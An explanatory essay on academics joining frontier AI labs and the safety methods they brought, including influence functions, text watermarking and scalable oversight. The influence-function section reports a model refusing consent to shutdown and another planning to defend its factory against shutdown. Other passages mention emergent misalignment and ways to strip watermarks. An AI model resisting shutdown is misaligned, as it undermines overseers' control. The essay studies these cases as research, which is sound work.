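# Academic Researchers Who Join Frontier AI Labs and the Safety Methods They Carry

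## Who is moving from universities to frontier AI labs, and what can they carry?

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They recruit heavily from universities. In 2026 their new staff included the chair of Berkeley's electrical engineering and computer science department, three prominent economists and a mathematician who had just won the top prize in his field. Some recruits joined to make AI models safer, others to make them more capable or to study how AI affects jobs.

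University researchers have produced many techniques for testing, training and monitoring AI models, while a handful of companies own the most capable models. A professor who joins one of these companies sometimes brings a technique along. But the company could also have read about the technique in a paper years before, bought it from a startup, or hired the professor for something else entirely. Telling these cases apart requires a few definitions, applied fairly strictly.

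### What counts as a method reaching a lab

A safety method is a technique for training, testing, understanding or monitoring a model so that it does less harm. In red teaming, for example, people or other programs try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can find and fix the weaknesses. Another example is a runtime guardrail, a program that checks a model's inputs and outputs while people are using it and blocks anything harmful. The term doesn't cover mathematical talent or a belief that labs should be more careful, though both may be useful.

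Research knowledge passes from universities to companies through channels such as papers, hiring, consulting and startups. The same method can pass through several channels at once, which is the main reason it is hard to tell whether a hire brought it to a lab. Suppose a researcher publishes a technique in March and joins a lab in June, and the lab is using the technique by December. Those dates are equally consistent with the researcher bringing the technique and with someone at the lab reading the paper in April.

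Adoption means documented use of a method by a lab on its own models, in research or in a released product. Sufficient evidence includes a lab's paper describing an experiment on one of its own models, or a system card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a new model and what the tests found. A press announcement about a hire is not enough. When Meta recruited three founders of the safety startup Virtue AI in June 2026, *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that they would help to stress-test and improve Meta's safety protocols. Because that work was only planned, evidence of adoption would be a later document describing a particular test or filter of theirs being used on a Meta model.

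This standard undercounts adoptions, because labs keep much of their work private and may use a method without announcing it. It also treats minor and major uses the same. A method that a lab tried once, on one model, for one paper, counts as an adoption even though it may never have been applied to a model the public uses.

The remaining distinction is between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is written down fully enough for a stranger to use. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn through practice or personal contact and that is hard to write down. Jam-making uses both. A beginner can follow a recipe that lists the fruit, the sugar and the temperature. Someone who has made jam for years can also tell from the way a drop hangs off the spoon that the pan needs two more minutes, but would struggle to put that into the recipe.

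In machine learning, a paper describes the training objective, the data and the main settings, and released code fills in most of the rest. But usually only the people who did the work know which settings matter, what a training run looks like shortly before it goes wrong, and which encouraging results disappeared when the experiment was repeated.

A lab can adopt a fully codified method without hiring anyone. If a stranger at OpenAI can rebuild the technique from the paper and the code, hiring its inventor might save some weeks but is not what made adoption possible. The more a method depends on tacit knowledge, the stronger the case that the lab acquired it by hiring the person. A method may stop depending on its inventor within a few years, as people write tutorials, publish code and record tricks they once shared only in conversation.

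### Four things a newcomer may carry

A researcher who joins a lab may bring a specific method, a research agenda, a general skill, or contacts and reputation. Only the first is method transfer in the strict sense. The others can matter as much or more, but they leave different evidence, and readers of an announcement can easily mistake them for a method.

Dawn Song, a computer security professor at Berkeley, shows that one person can hold all of them. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in June 2026, in *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, that Song had joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs as a vice president of AI research, along with her Virtue AI co-founders Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo and other members of the team.

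Song's best-known method is dynamic taint analysis, described in a classic 2005 paper. The technique labels any data that enters a program from an untrusted source, follows the labels as the program runs, and raises an alarm if labelled data ends up somewhere dangerous, such as the slot that determines which instruction the computer executes next. Competent engineers who have never met Song can build this from published descriptions, and many have over the past two decades. So if an engineer at Meta used taint analysis, Song's arrival would do little to explain why.

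Song's research agenda is broader. It covers the security of AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks by acting through other software, and includes views about which attacks on them deserve attention. She also brings general skill in designing tests. About two weeks before the move, her Berkeley group released Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for whether AI agents can do economically valuable work across many real occupations. It isn't a safety test, but a person who can design a good test of one kind can often design another. She brings her reputation too, and 机器之心 lists a MacArthur fellowship and a first place among the world's most cited computer security scholars. The same report notes that Meta has to persuade regulators and the public that its models can withstand misuse. A famous name helps with that even if Meta runs no new tests.

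To show that a researcher brought a specific method to a lab, one has to name the technique, find it in print or in use before the researcher moved, and find the lab using it afterwards. An agenda is harder to trace. A professor who persuades a lab to take agent security seriously might do more good there than any single tool, but the lab probably had other reasons to take up the subject, such as customers whose agents had misbehaved. Skill is harder still to trace because it produces new methods, invented inside the company with the company's computers, and it would be odd to say those came from a university.

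The name of a technique can often refer to either a method or a research agenda. "Automated red teaming" can mean one particular program that writes attacks on a model and keeps the ones that succeed, or the whole line of research on getting machines to do this work. A system card that mentions automated red teaming therefore doesn't establish that the lab adopted any given academic's version. Details such as how the attacks are generated or scored also have to match.

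A researcher's reputation can change what a company is able to do without changing any model. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) observes that companies hiring academics gain expertise that keeps some of an outsider's authority. Chad Jones, a Stanford economist who studies economic growth, joined Anthropic in 2026 and took a seat that July on a Federal Reserve task force on AI. Anthropic says Jones serves on it as an independent expert. This need not be improper, and Jones no doubt has plenty to tell the task force, but reputation is a different kind of thing from a technique for testing a model.

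### The forms a move takes

Professors who made well-known moves in 2026 usually took a leave of absence, which lets them work elsewhere for a fixed time and keep their university posts. Jones is on leave, and Tiku reported that the economists Anton Korinek, who went from the University of Virginia to Anthropic, and Alexander Imas, who went from Chicago to Google, are too. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, is on leave from Duke. At first, the arrangement suits both sides, because the professor can go back if the job disappoints and the university hopes to get its professor back with new experience.

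Sometimes, however, researchers on leave resign from their universities. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois who works on decision theory and the philosophy of AI, went on leave to Anthropic and then decided to give up his associate professorship and stay. Leiter Reports, a blog about the philosophy profession, reported his decision in *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026).

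Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information, a technology news site, that most of his colleagues on leave at AI labs would probably choose industry when the time came. He reasoned that anyone who has used a lab's computing resources will find it very hard to return to graduate students with almost none. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of that reporting by 张, gives no return rates, so this is one well-placed person's forecast. It does suggest that "on leave" describes a researcher's contract and shouldn't be read as a prediction that they will return.

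A professor who resigns gives up the post, and with it the students, the laboratory and the freedom to choose what to publish. In the first year, whether a professor resigns or takes leave may make little difference to the transfer of a method, since the same person brings the same knowledge to the company. It matters more for whether anything comes back to the university.

Researchers with part-time posts, by contrast, work at both a university and a lab in the same week, so they can carry unfinished ideas in either direction long before anyone writes them up. Fortune (2025) reported that this arrangement was common before ChatGPT, when OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's research division often let established academics keep a university appointment. Academics disagree about whether it has become rarer. Some professors told the magazine that nothing had changed, while Bari, an academic at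 New York University, attributed a decline to intense competition for talent. These are impressions of each person's own part of the field, and all of them could be accurate.

Many researchers join a lab as their first job after the doctorate. They have no post to leave and usually no one announces the move, so counts of departing professors omit them. That is a serious gap for anyone interested in methods, because a new graduate has often spent several years on one technique and knows its practical difficulties well.

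A professor can also found a supplier, a company that sells safety tools or testing to the labs. Virtue AI was one. It offered automated red teaming and runtime guardrails for AI agents, and it had worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI before Meta recruited its founders, according to 전 (2026), in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*, a Korean news report. Software of this kind is codified in an unusual way: a customer can run it without being able to read it. A supplier can also serve competing labs at the same time, which an employee cannot. Founding a company is no rarity among academics who leave. According to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*, Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin documented 211 departures of AI faculty from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, and 62 of those professors, about three in ten, left to found startups. (Startups of all kinds, that is.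 Few of them can have had anything to do with safety.)

In a team hire, or "reverse-acquihire", a company takes on a startup's founders and key staff without buying the startup. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that technology firms are spending billions of dollars on such deals. A team hire probably helps methods transfer because it moves several people together, and tacit knowledge is often spread among them. One person may understand the attack generator, for example, while another knows why the data look the way they do.

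The Virtue AI case also shows how short such a stay can be. Meta hired the group in late June and had let the recruits go by the start of October. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," a Meta spokesperson said in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026). According to 전, the stated reason was a clash of working styles, and the spokesperson added that Meta's lab would keep working on safety and alignment. Three months is long enough to hand over code but probably too short to teach a large organisation the judgement that goes with it, and the team took with them whatever they had not yet passed on to colleagues.

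Careers often mix these forms. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton, then a professor at Toronto, sold Google a startup that had grown out of his academic laboratory, and joined Google with two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Chikis, Dinlersoz and Goldschlag) treats this as an early sign of the shift of AI research towards companies with large computing resources. It could be counted as a professor's move, as two students' moves or as the sale of a company.

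### How many have moved, and to do what

*The Atlantic*, an American magazine, produced the most cited count of the 2026 departures. It found that at least 22 professors from leading US universities had left or taken leave to join four of the labs, and that roughly 80 or more current or former professors worked at those labs. The second figure is a headcount, so it can include people who left academia long ago.

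The departures look numerous compared with the older record. Gofman and Jin counted 211 over fifteen years, or about 14 a year, across all of North America and every kind of company. The comparison is rough because the two counts use different lists of universities and define the field differently. For example, a study of AI faculty would be unlikely to include an economics professor. Still, the comparison fits the longer trend. Boston Consulting Group (2026) cites figures showing that industry's hiring of AI faculty has risen eightfold since 2006.

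People who stayed at universities also give an impression of the scale. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) and Bharat Chandar describe friends and colleagues leaving academic posts at prestigious institutions, including their own, Stanford and the University of Texas. Press lists of departures need more care because they often combine moves out of universities with moves between companies. *他们为什么都去了 AI Lab？* (Wu, 2026), a Chinese-language essay surveying 2026 moves, groups Jelani Nelson, a computer scientist who moved from Berkeley, with two people who moved between companies, John Jumper from Google DeepMind to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer from Google to OpenAI.

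There is no separate public count of professors who took safety posts. The best available substitute is to take the academics the press named in 2026 and check what work each went to do.

| Professor | Lab | Work at the lab | Form of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelani Nelson | Anthropic | pre-training | leave |
| Chad Jones | Anthropic | economics | leave |
| Anton Korinek | Anthropic | economics | leave |
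| Alexander Imas | Google | economics | leave |
| Ben Levinstein | Anthropic | unspecified; a philosopher | leave, then resignation |
| Rahul Jain | Google DeepMind | unspecified; studied reinforcement learning | leave |
| Maissam Barkeshli | Anthropic | unspecified | unspecified |
| Jacob Tsimerman | OpenAI | safety | leave |
| Dawn Song, Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo | Meta | safety | team hire, over by October |

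Nelson's move to pre-training is the clearest example of a hire outside safety. Pre-training is the first and largest stage in building a model, during which the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. Labs usually try to improve this stage to make models more capable. Nelson is an algorithms theorist known for methods of summarising huge streams of data in very little memory, a skill that a pre-training team would clearly want. Work on pre-training can affect safety, for instance when engineers decide which dangerous material to leave out of the data, but nothing in the report of Nelson's move suggests a connection to safety.

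The economists went for a different purpose, which Tiku describes as producing research for decision-makers in government and business at a time when the public is anxious about jobs and lawmakers are reluctant to act without more data. A study of how many call-centre workers lose their jobs doesn't change how a model behaves, so it falls outside the definition of a safety method, though it is arguably work on the harms of AI in a broad sense. Philosophers are harder to classify. One could be working out how a model should weigh conflicting instructions, which is close to a training technique, or writing essays about the company's responsibilities. Levinstein's academic fields are consistent with either kind of work.

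Professors' reasons for moving help explain the mixture. Tiku lists access to coveted data, immense computing resources, better pay, possible stock options and the chance to work on what the companies present as the world's most urgent problem. Frazier adds that lab staff use models months ahead of anything the public can get. These advantages appeal to an algorithms theorist or a labour economist about as much as to a safety researcher.

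By this tally, four of the eleven named professors went to do safety work. That fraction can't be reliably applied to *The Atlantic*'s 22 or its 80, because journalists pick famous and surprising examples, and two or three of the unspecified posts might involve safety. The count of four also depends on the date and the countries covered. Three of the four joined Meta in a single team hire and had left by October, so any summer tally that included them was soon out of date. The fourth, Tsimerman, came from the University of Toronto, so a count of professors leaving US universities would not include him.

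## What did professors bring to the labs they joined?

Of the well-known academics whom labs hired to work on safety or related questions, Roger Grosse is the one whose university papers most resemble those of the lab he joined.

### Roger Grosse and influence functions

Grosse has remained an associate professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, and his university page lists a second job on Anthropic's Alignment Science team. There he works on training data attribution, which means finding the training examples responsible for something a model does. In his December 2023 talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions* (Grosse, 2023), he described himself as a visiting researcher at Anthropic, working with two of his Toronto students, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil.

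Tracing a model's output to its training data matters for safety because the same output can have very different causes. Someone told an early prototype of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. It replied that it did not consent and that it enjoyed living and learning. The model may have copied a line from a science fiction novel, or it may have drawn something more general from thousands of texts. Reading more of its replies wouldn't settle the matter, but knowing which training texts made that reply more likely would help. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) set out to explain this case, among others, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

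The obvious method is to remove a text from the training data, train the model again and see whether the reply changes. Since pretraining a large model already cost millions of dollars in 2023, nobody can do this text by text. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to find data points with an outsized effect on an analysis, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. The estimate is

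$$\text{influence} = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L$$

$L$ is the model's loss on one training example, which measures how badly the model predicts that example. $\nabla L$ contains the rate at which that loss changes with each of the model's parameters. $f$ is the quantity to be explained, such as the log-probability of the shutdown reply, and $\nabla f$ contains the same rates for $f$. $H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the parameters move away from their trained values.

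The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. Giving the example more weight pushes the parameters in the direction $-\nabla L$. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ turns that push into a movement, which is large where the loss is flat and small where the rest of the data tightly constrain the parameters. Multiplying by $\nabla f$ then gives the effect of that movement on the reply.

For example, suppose a model's only parameter is the average of 99 numbers, fitted by minimising half the squared distance to each number, and that this average is 10. The curvature is then 1. For a new number, 110, the gradient is 10 − 110 = −100, so the influence on the average is 100. One example among 99 has a weight of 1/99, so the predicted change is 100/99, or about 1.01. The true change is exactly 1, because the 100 numbers average 11. The estimate is slightly off because it assumes the average changes linearly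 with the new number's weight, while the true response is curved. In a neural network, the response can be much more curved.

The formula is hard to use in practice because it needs the inverse of the Hessian, $H$, which has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ has 10^18 entries. The usual workaround was an iterative calculation that could take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to had 300 million parameters.

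Grosse already had a way around this problem from his work on training neural networks faster. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced the method, called K-FAC. A training algorithm that takes account of curvature can make much more progress with each step, but it has to deal with the same enormous matrix.

K-FAC approximates the matrix layer by layer. Within a layer, the gradient for a single weight is the activity of its input multiplied by an error signal at its output, so each entry of the layer's curvature matrix is the average of a product of two input activities and two error signals. K-FAC averages the activity products and the error-signal products separately, then multiplies the two averages. It stores the input averages in one small matrix and the output averages in another. The Kronecker product of these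 matrices, in which every entry of the first multiplies a whole copy of the second, approximates the layer's full matrix.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 10^6 weights, so its curvature matrix has 10^6 × 10^6 = 10^12 entries. The two small factors that replace it have 1,000 × 1,000 = 10^6 entries each, or two million in total. Inversion also takes less computation, because the inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses. Inverting the two factors takes roughly 2 × 10^9 operations, compared with 10^18 for the full matrix.

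Martens and Grosse admitted that this was a major approximation, unlikely to be exact under any realistic assumptions, but found that it captured the coarse structure of the true matrix. Anthropic used EK-FAC, a refinement published by George and colleagues in 2018, which keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and measures the curvature along each one individually.

A second ingredient also came from Toronto. The classical formula assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the parameters, but neural networks have many equally good settings and developers usually stop training early. In 2022 Bae, Grosse and colleagues found that in this situation the formula estimates roughly the effect of pulling the trained model towards one example while penalising any drift from its current parameters and outputs. This is a more modest quantity than the effect of full retraining, but it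 is well defined. In practice, estimating it means replacing $H$ with a better-behaved approximation and adding a small constant that keeps the inverse stable.

### What Anthropic found, and what followed

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four Anthropic research models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest was more than 170 times the size of the previous record. They first checked accuracy on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC's estimates matched the reference values about as well as the iterative method's and took a small fraction of the time. Grosse said in his talk that the team had originally thought of EK-FAC as a naive baseline.

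They still had to compute a gradient for every training text they wanted to consider, and doing so for the whole corpus would have taken as much compute as pretraining. To avoid this, they first kept only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This filter missed the most interesting cases, texts that resembled the reply in theme but not in wording. So they also scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, and compressed the queries so that dozens of them could share one pass through the data.

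For the smallest model, the texts that most influenced the shutdown reply had little to do with its meaning. One, about Anglican bishops in colonial America, merely shared the word "existing" with the reply. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which a scientist says goodbye to the computer Hal, and the next described a man struggling to survive in a desert. The team also translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports that English texts influenced the translated replies considerably more as model size increased. According to Grosse, this influence was close to zero in the smallest model, while in the largest it was as strong as the influence on the English reply.

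Influence was concentrated, but it came from more than a handful of texts. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. For the eight queries whose distributions the team plotted, any single sequence would have multiplied the probability of the reply by less than 2.7. This suggests that the model wasn't just reciting a few memorised passages.

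The team also examined a reply in which the assistant, asked to think like a superintelligent agent, planned to make paperclips and defend its factory against shutdown. The texts that most influenced the reply were mostly articles about the dangers of AI. Grosse and colleagues took this as evidence that the model was imitating descriptions of dangerous AI rather than working out the plan itself. They rightly called the evidence weak. If a model had learned to plan from many examples, each one might have too little influence to appear at the top of the list.

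The most convincing result concerned word order. The team invented a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and estimated how much various training sentences would help a model complete it. Rewording made little difference as long as the office came before the name. When the name came first, the sentence had no more influence than the name alone. Another research group then fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts stated in one order and tested it on the other. Grosse reported that it did no better than chance. That experiment used actual training, so it is an independent check that the method had detected something real.

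This is adoption in research, but not in a product. The four models were separate from the ones behind Claude. The study also covered only pretraining, while much of an assistant's behavior depends on fine-tuning, the later training that turns a general model into an assistant.

The debate has since centred on fine-tuning. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. The paper attributed this to approximation errors, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the possibility that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. The last objection is the most serious, because a better approximation of $H$ would not remove it. It doesn't refute the 2023 findings, which concerned pretraining and had some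 support from the word-order experiment, but it is a good reason not to assume that the method also works for fine-tuning.

*Concept Influence* (2026) describes a more practical test using emergent misalignment, the tendency of a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples to misbehave in unrelated situations. The researchers ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence, removed some, retrained the model and measured how "evil" or sycophantic it had become. If the ranking is right, removing the most influential examples should leave the best-behaved model. According to *Matthew Kowal*, a page on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, simple approximations matched or beat standard influence functions in work of this kind and ran over 20 times faster, but performed worse when the data shifted significantly. This partly weakens the case for elaborate curvature estimates, although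 ignoring curvature had clearly worsened the results in the 2023 study.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also warns that any single family of methods may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports the claim they want to make. Grosse has continued to work on attribution. His *Publications* page lists several more papers on it at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024 and 2025, including one on better approximations of the inverse curvature. On its page *Roger Grosse*, MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers, offers projects on improving influence functions and using them to study emergent misalignment.

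The same people took the same approximation from Toronto to Anthropic, partly through a student's doctoral research. It's less clear that Anthropic had to bring Grosse in to get it. K-FAC had been in print for eight years, other researchers had written the refinement, and *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) now explains how to build it. But nobody had applied it to the influence functions of a large language model before Anthropic did. Perhaps that took people who had worked with K-FAC for years and knew how far they could trust it. Or perhaps it took Anthropic's models, data and engineers, one of whom, Nelson Elhage, built the core infrastructure. Both probably mattered, but one case isn't enough to separate their effects.

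### Scott Aaronson's watermark

Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing at the University of Texas at Austin, went to OpenAI without a safety method. When a reader of his blog asked what it would take for him to work on AI alignment, he answered that he wanted a concrete problem he could make progress on. Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's safety group, read the exchange and emailed him. Aaronson told AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, that he had been unwilling to move his family. OpenAI let him work remotely and keep running his quantum computing group, and paid his salary so that he didn't have to teach. His leave from the university began in 2022 and lasted two years instead of the planned one.

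Complexity theorists have proved that a weak but clever questioner can force a far more powerful and untrustworthy respondent to reveal the truth about certain mathematical questions. OpenAI hoped Aaronson could help people do the same with an AI more capable than themselves. He never got this beyond an analogy, because the theorems apply only to precise mathematical statements and nobody has one for "this AI means well". He made more progress by thinking about how people would misuse GPT, OpenAI's language model. Most of the misuses he thought of, from cheating on essays to mass propaganda, depended on concealing that GPT had written the text.

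A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability $p_i$ to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme changes only how the software picks. A function with a secret key takes each candidate token and the few tokens before it (five in total in his version) and produces a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. The software then picks the token with the largest value of $r_i^{1/p_i}$.

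Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the function gives them $r$ values of 0.5 and 0.9. The first scores $0.5^{1/0.9}$, or about 0.46, and the second scores $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, so the more likely token is chosen despite its lower $r$. The less likely token would be chosen only if its $r$ were above about 0.93.

Over many choices, each token wins exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. The chance that $r_i^{1/p_i}$ falls below some value $x$ equals the chance that $r_i$ falls below $x^{p_i}$, which is simply $x^{p_i}$. For token $i$ to win with a score of $x$, every other token has to score less than $x$. Adding up over all values of $x$, its chance of winning is

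$$\int_0^1 p_i x^{p_i-1}\prod_{j\neq i}x^{p_j}\,dx=\int_0^1 p_i\,x^{(p_1+\dots+p_k)-1}\,dx=p_i$$

The last step works because the probabilities sum to 1, which makes the exponent zero. A reader without the key therefore sees text drawn from the model's own distribution, with no loss of quality.

Someone with the key can see that the winning tokens tend to have $r$ values close to 1. The detector therefore recomputes $r$ for each token in a document and adds up $\log(1/(1-r))$. Each token contributes 1 on average in ordinary text and more in watermarked text. The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model's probabilities. The length of text it needs depends on how much freedom the model had in choosing its words. If the average entropy, a measure of that freedom, falls by half, the detector needs four times as many tokens. Text that gives the model little choice, such as a list of the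 first 200 prime numbers, leaves almost no room for a watermark.

In his November 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson reported that the OpenAI engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner had built a working prototype of the watermarking scheme, and that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough to detect the signal. He hoped that OpenAI would include it in future releases. He also acknowledged that, although most of the signal survives changing a few words or reordering sentences, having another model paraphrase the text removes it, as does asking for an essay in French and running it through a translation program.

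OpenAI never released the watermark. In a 2024 statement reproduced in BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool*, the company said that the watermark was highly accurate but easy to defeat with translation or another model, and that it might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) explained that its teams had prioritised audio and images over text. Aaronson also told Axios, in *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), that OpenAI was wary of a public detector because attackers could test their edits against it.

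Commercial worries may have weighed more. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson recalls that OpenAI feared customers would dislike the watermark and switch to a competitor. The technical objections can't be the only reason OpenAI didn't release the watermark, because he had described the most important of them while he was still hoping for a release. The public did not seem hostile to the idea either. Willison (2024), quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, mentions a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, in which people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But people who supported such a tool could still prefer a chatbot that didn't watermark the text they used themselves.

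Google DeepMind hadn't hired Aaronson, but SynthID, a system it deployed in its Gemini models, includes a scheme he calls extremely similar to his. He had explained his idea in public, so Google's researchers may have learned it from him or arrived at it separately. He complains that Google has given very few people access to the detector, which makes it of little use to teachers.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes labels for images, extended in July to audio using Google's SynthID. In an update on October 5, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the work to text in the European Union to comply with the EU's AI Act. This doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI has revived Aaronson's scheme, because there are other ways to mark text, including SynthID's.

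The prototype counts as adoption in research. Employing the method's inventor got OpenAI to a prototype within about five months, but made no visible difference to whether the method reached the public. A company that is the only one watermarking its text risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Having experts on staff doesn't change that, but a law that applies to every company selling in Europe does.

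Aaronson's scheme is now used in teaching. Slides for a 2025 course at the University of California, San Diego, list it as the first of several "distortion-free" watermarks and report that about half of the student groups correctly implemented it for DNA sequences. A common mistake was to use the model's likelihoods in the detection score. Capable people can therefore misapply even a one-line rule, but having a teacher correct them costs much less than hiring Aaronson.

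### Sam Bowman and Anca Dragan

Sam Bowman and Anca Dragan brought research agendas. Bowman, who took leave from New York University to join Anthropic, works on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise a model whose knowledge of a task exceeds their own.

At NYU, Bowman's group helped create QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages several thousand words long. The length makes it useful for studying oversight, because a judge without time to read the passage has to rely on help from someone who has. The group also tried showing judges short arguments for competing answers, but this did not make them more accurate. At Anthropic, Bowman and colleagues used QuALITY in a similar experiment for *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People with limited time could chat with an unreliable AI assistant, and they did better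 than either the assistant alone or unassisted people.

QuALITY went from the university to the lab, but anyone could download the dataset. Bowman more likely contributed his judgement about what to test and his experience of which kinds of help had already failed. He is also the last-named author on Grosse's influence function study, a position that machine learning papers often give to a senior researcher, so his role in setting the agenda may have included supporting other people's methods as well as his own.

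Dragan's research at Berkeley aimed to have machines learn what people want from how people behave. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, describes a robot whose designer wrote its goal with only familiar terrain in mind. If the robot takes that goal literally in a new place with lava, which the designer never considered, it may drive straight through. The paper's method instead treats the written goal as evidence of what the designer wants. The robot infers which true goals would have led a sensible designer to write those instructions for the original terrain, and because lava would be disastrous under some of them, it goes round.

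In 2024 Google DeepMind put Dragan in charge of its work on AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers had published the modern technique for training AI on human ratings in 2017, years before she took the job. Labs' use of it to train chatbots is therefore not evidence of her influence, though it resembles her agenda in inferring what people want from their choices. Crediting her with bringing a method would require a document showing that something like inverse reward design was used on a Gemini model. Her larger influence is probably over which projects get people and computers.

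### Skills from other fields

Boaz Barak, a Harvard theorist known for his work on cryptography and computational complexity, had studied watermarks, as Aaronson had. Aaronson names Barak among the people whose insights went well beyond his own. At OpenAI, however, Barak co-wrote *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), which describes training a model on the text of its safety rules so that it reasons through them before answering. This method does not obviously draw on cryptography. A theorist's habit of asking exactly what a rule implies may well help with such work, but it is a general skill, and the method originated at OpenAI.

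Ben Levinstein had written about language models before he left Illinois for Anthropic. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), he and Daniel Herrmann examined programs meant to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether it represents a statement as true. The programs failed in basic ways, for instance when the researchers negated the statements. Finding such failures is useful to a lab, but Anthropic has not said publicly what Levinstein works on, so any link between the paper and his job is a guess.

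Of these professors, OpenAI's hire Jacob Tsimerman came from the field furthest from AI. He won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in July 2026, largely for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, which concerns how special points are distributed in certain geometric spaces. Days later he announced that he would leave the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reported that he was leaving the university, while the podcast TOE (2026) described his departure from academia as temporary.

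He had some connection to the subject, having co-written a 2025 paper on futures in which AI kills most or all of humanity. The paper catalogued disasters but didn't offer a technique for preventing them. He does have a record of taking tools from one area of mathematics into another where nobody was using them. He told Quanta Magazine (*Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else*, 2026) that mathematicians could help explain how systems of AI agents behave, and could prove that such systems won't act in unintended ways. He argued that the stakes call for a very high level of assurance.

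We don't yet know whether that will work. Tsimerman started only a few months ago, and Aaronson's experience suggests one difficulty. Aaronson could prove theorems about his watermark because it sits outside the model, as a wrapper around its probabilities, but he found it much harder to prove anything useful about the model's internals. Luca Ambrogioni, a machine learning professor, compared Tsimerman's appointment to hiring Lionel Messi as a project manager. The comparison assumes that OpenAI wants Tsimerman for something other than solving hard problems, which is not yet clear.

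### How famous names distort the picture

Grosse is the only one of the seven whose work can be clearly traced from a particular university technique to published experiments on a lab's models. The seven are easy to study because they were already well known, so their record does not show that about one professor in seven brings a method. Professors usually become well known for finished work that other people have read and used, so these professors' methods are more likely than most to be in print already. This makes hiring look less necessary than it may be for a newer technique that only a few people can get to work. The press also favors famous names, so an assistant professor with a good way of testing models may change jobs without anyone writing about it.

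The evidence is also skewed toward work that the labs allowed to become public. Anthropic published Grosse's study in great detail, and OpenAI was happy for Aaronson to talk about his safety work. If either company had kept quiet, outsiders would have seen another famous hire with no visible results.

Crediting each case to one famous person leaves out other people who did the work. Kirchner, an engineer already at OpenAI, built the prototype of Aaronson's watermark. The influence function study lists Grosse and his students Bae and Anil as its three core research contributors, with equal credit.

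## What did doctoral students bring when they joined lab teams?

Far more doctoral students than professors go to work for companies. In 2024 alone, 288 people with new AI doctorates from the United States and Canada took jobs in industry, compared with the 22 professors in *The Atlantic*'s count. Most of the 288 presumably went to companies that aren't frontier labs.

### Where new AI PhDs go

The figure of 288 comes from the Computing Research Association's survey of university departments, which Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) uses for its annual report. According to HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, 40.9 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2011 and 41.6 percent went into academia. By 2022, 70.7 percent went into industry and 20.0 percent into academia.

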